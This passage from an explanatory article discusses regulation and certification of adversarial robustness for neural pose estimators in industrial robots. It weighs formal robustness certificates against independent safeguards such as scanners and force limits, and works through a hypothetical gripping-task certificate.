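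Both authorities therefore accept test evidence, and neither requires a proof of robustness. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025) describes their policies as complementary but different.

### Industrial robots and EU law

ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, relies mostly on independent safety functions. Its 2025 edition covers protective stops, limits on speed and force, and cybersecurity where an attack could make the robot unsafe. Each safety function must reach a required reliability, commonly performance level d, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. The standard doesn't require a proof that a neural network is robust.

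Testing alone could hardly show that a pose network reaches this level. At 30 images per second, the network processes 108,000 images an hour, so if every wrong pose counted as a dangerous failure, no more than about one image in 100 billion could be wrong. Manufacturers therefore have a strong reason to give the safety function to a laser scanner or force sensor and use the pose network only for the task itself.

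The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to cause a hazard. It also requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against intentional corruption. A printed adversarial patch does not alter software or stored data, so the rule on malicious attempts probably fits it better. Neither rule prescribes a proof or a particular test. The Regulation also requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". That phrase fits networks with fixed weights less well than systems that continue to learn.

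The AI Act mentions adversarial examples by name and requires providers of high-risk systems to include measures to prevent, detect and respond to them "where appropriate". The draft cybersecurity standard *prEN 18282* (iTeh Standards) uses almost the same wording. This wording allows tests, detectors and other safeguards as well as proofs. A second draft standard, prEN 18229-2, covers accuracy and robustness. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), expected it to become the basis for assessing both. At the time, it was not yet a harmonised standard, the kind that manufacturers can use to show compliance with the Act, and an amendment to the Act was pending.

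Some pose estimators may fall outside these requirements. AI in a machine generally counts as high-risk if it is a safety component and the machine needs an outside assessment. If a network only guides the gripper and a separate scanner protects people, the network might not qualify. The European Commission invited comments until June 2026 on draft guidance about this classification, according to Digital Watch's *EU publishes draft guidance on high-risk AI classification under AI Act* (2026).

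### The case for certificates

Reliability figures such as one dangerous failure per million hours describe faults that happen by chance, but an attacker looks for the worst case and can repeat it. If two vision networks each produce a dangerous pose on one image in 10,000, and their errors are independent, both fail on one image in 100 million. But one pattern might make both fail whenever it is in view, and that figure would then not apply. The kaleidoscopic discs and the patch optimised on FastWAM both worked on models the attackers had not accessed.

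If a company sells 1,000 robot arms that use the same network, one printable pattern might work on all of them, and the company might not learn of it until someone is injured. Tests can't rule out such a pattern, because the largest error they find is only a lower bound on the worst possible error. A certificate rules out every such pattern within its perturbation set, including attacks nobody had thought of when the engineers wrote the proof.

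Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, make this argument for limits on the total size of a pixel change. They prove that a classifier's accuracy under any attack of the certified size is at least the share of inputs that it classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust. Their proof assumes that inputs with different correct answers differ by at least twice the certified size.

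The matching assumption can fail for pose estimation. The 10 cm object from the earlier examples spans 30.0 pixels at 2 m and 29.6 pixels at 2.03 m, so each edge moves by about 0.2 pixels. If a plain object is 50 levels brighter than its background, the pixels along its edges change by about 11 levels. An attacker who may change each value by 8 levels can turn either image into the one halfway between them. No estimator can then get both distances right to within 1 cm, so a certificate with that tolerance is impossible for at least one of the two images. The engineers need a nearer camera, a larger target or a second measurement.

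### The case for independent safeguards

If engineers set a safety scanner's stopping distance for the arm's full speed, the scanner protects people equally well whether the estimated pose is right, slightly wrong or chosen by an attacker. This is true whether the attacker uses a patch, a backdoor or a change that nobody knows how to describe mathematically. If the stop function fails dangerously less than once per million hours, its failure rate stays below that limit even when every pose is wrong. No current certificate for a pose network covers such a wide range of attacks.

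Physical limits work the same way. The arm in the earlier stopping-distance example needs 10 cm to stop from 0.5 m/s but less than 4 cm from 0.25 m/s, whatever the network outputs. Operating restrictions can also make attacks harder. A closed cell with a fixed lamp and controlled access keeps out most strangers with printed patterns, although an employee could still accidentally bring in a tray liner that confuses the network.

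NASA (2024) recommends combining such measures for aircraft and other autonomous systems. Rigorously checked monitors enforce safe limits while the system runs, even if the learned component is untrusted. The safety argument then covers the mission, the surroundings, the component, the monitors and the backup plans together. This fits the FAA's rule about mitigating failures because the rule doesn't require the network itself to be free of them.

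These safeguards need an independent sensor and a safe action to take when that sensor detects danger. A robot arm on a fixed base usually has both, but an aircraft landing by camera after its GPS has failed may have neither. A proof about the vision system is therefore much more useful for that aircraft than for a robot cell with a working scanner.

Independent safeguards protect only against the hazards they were designed for. A scanner that detects people won't prevent a gripper from crushing a battery or breaking a glass vial. Force limits might help, but a fragile object can break at a force that is harmless to a person.

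### The dispute over what certificates prove

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure and may harm security. Their main objection, which they call "detection without distinction", is that a certificate doesn't show whether an input has already been attacked. Suppose a patch makes a network place a box 5 cm too far left. If further changes of up to 8 levels barely move this wrong estimate, a verifier can correctly certify it. Cullen and colleagues conclude that only a missing certificate gives the user reliable information to act on.

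Mangal and colleagues prove a seemingly opposite result, but they assume that the attacker's change is no larger than the certified size. They consider a classifier that answers only when a verifier certifies the image it has received, and they show that a certified image is not an adversarial example. Under their assumption, the original image is among those the verifier checked, so the network would have given it the same answer. The two results are compatible because the patch in the example exceeds this limit. Cullen and colleagues accept that the answer stays constant when the attacker stays within the limit, but add that it may still be incorrect.

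The disagreement is therefore mostly about how useful it is to study attackers with such a limit. Mangal and colleagues report the common criticism that real attackers don't obey the limit and rarely control every pixel. They reply that resistance to tiny changes is a minimum requirement for safety-critical use, and that nobody can exactly define the set of images that look alike to a person. The same methods can also cover certain more realistic changes, such as rotation, by limiting the angle instead of the pixels. Durand and colleagues did this for camera motion.

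Cullen and colleagues object that an attacker can also change how the perturbation is distributed. For example, a certificate for changes with a Euclidean length of up to 1 covers changing one colour value from black to white, but not changing every value of a 640 by 480 image by one level, which nobody would notice.

Cullen and colleagues' second objection is that engineers have no clear criteria for choosing a certification method. Papers rarely compare the computing time and memory that different approaches need, and the yearly verification competition leaves out randomised smoothing. A certified distance of 2 is also hard to interpret without knowing how far apart ordinary images are. Mangal and colleagues recommend training networks to have a known, small limit on how fast the output can change, because checking this limit is fast enough for live use. Verifying an existing network, even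 a small one, can take up to five minutes per image.

The evidence for this recommendation is still modest. Mangal and colleagues cite a rise of more than 50 percent in the best verified accuracy on benchmarks such as CIFAR-10, which has colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. Their comparison certifies changes with a length of 36/255. Spread evenly over such an image, a change of that length alters each colour value by about two-thirds of a level. Cullen and colleagues note that these methods work with fewer network designs than smoothing does and often certify smaller changes.

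Their last objection is to the word "guaranteed". A company that believes its model is guaranteed to be robust might leave out other protections, and the certificate would then be what they call "security theater". They agree that even a partial improvement is worth having, but think that misleading descriptions could outweigh the benefit. This is plausible, but they support it mainly by comparison with privacy guarantees and cite no study of how people use robustness certificates. A safety case can reduce this risk by stating exactly what the certificate covers.

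### A certificate for one gripping task

In a draft standard on neural network robustness, ISO/IEC defines stability as output that stays the same under specified perturbations. A pose estimate nearly always changes slightly under such perturbations, so its certificate also needs a tolerance, which engineers can work out from the task.

In a hypothetical example, an arm picks boxes 6 cm wide from a flat tray, using one still image per pick. Its gripper opens to 8 cm and has fingers 2 cm wide, which leaves 10 mm of clearance on each side. Errors in arm position and camera calibration take up 2 mm each, and turning the box by 5 degrees takes up about 1 mm. This leaves 5 mm for the sideways error of the pose estimate, and the engineers allow 4 mm.

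| Part of the certificate | Hypothetical entry |
|---|---|
| Perturbation set | Any uniform brightness change of up to 10 levels out of 255 |
| Proven limit | No change in the set moves the estimate by more than 2 mm across the box, 5 mm along it or 2 degrees |
| Pose tolerance | 4 mm across the box, 15 mm along it and 5 degrees from the true pose |
| Operating conditions | One type of box, fully visible; fixed camera and lamp; no pixels at pure black or white; one named software version |
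| Share of inputs covered | 2,760 of 3,000 test images, or 92 percent |
| Action without a certificate | Keep the gripper raised and take a new image; after a second failure, leave the box for a worker |

The verifier checks each new image before the gripper moves down. If someone has changed the brightness by no more than 10 levels, the unaltered image is in the set the verifier checks, and the pose estimated from it is within 2 mm of the pose estimated from the new image. Suppose the largest errors on the 3,000 unaltered test images were 2 mm across the box, 10 mm along it and 3 degrees. Adding these to the proven limits gives the pose tolerance in the table.

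The limit is proven mathematically, but the errors on unaltered images are measured in tests. Passing 3,000 tests in a row shows with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 0.1 percent of such images have errors larger than the test permits. At 180 picks an hour, that still allows a bad grasp every five or six hours. That rate might be acceptable if the only result is a damaged box, but it is far higher than one dangerous failure per million hours. The safety case therefore has to rely on a scanner and a force limit to protect people.

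The limit would also be hard to prove, because the proof has to cover the whole calculation from image to pose. Luo and Liu's method could provide only the keypoint part of that proof, and the engineers would also have to make the verifier fast enough for a pick every 20 seconds.

The factory can use the share of images covered to estimate how often the arm will stop. From 3,000 images, the engineers can be 95 percent confident that the true share is above 89 percent under the same conditions. At 92 percent, about 14 picks an hour need a second image, which may fail for the same reason as the first. Mangal and colleagues warn that an attacker can cause such failures. In this cell, that would slow production but would not send the gripper to the wrong place.

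Patches, added objects and changes to individual pixels are outside the perturbation set, so the safety case has to cover them separately, for example through controlled access to the cell, tests with printed patterns and the force limit. The certificate also applies to only one software version. The FAA expects each new version of a trained network to go through safety assurance again, and the same should apply here if the company retrains the network, replaces the lamp or starts packing a different box.
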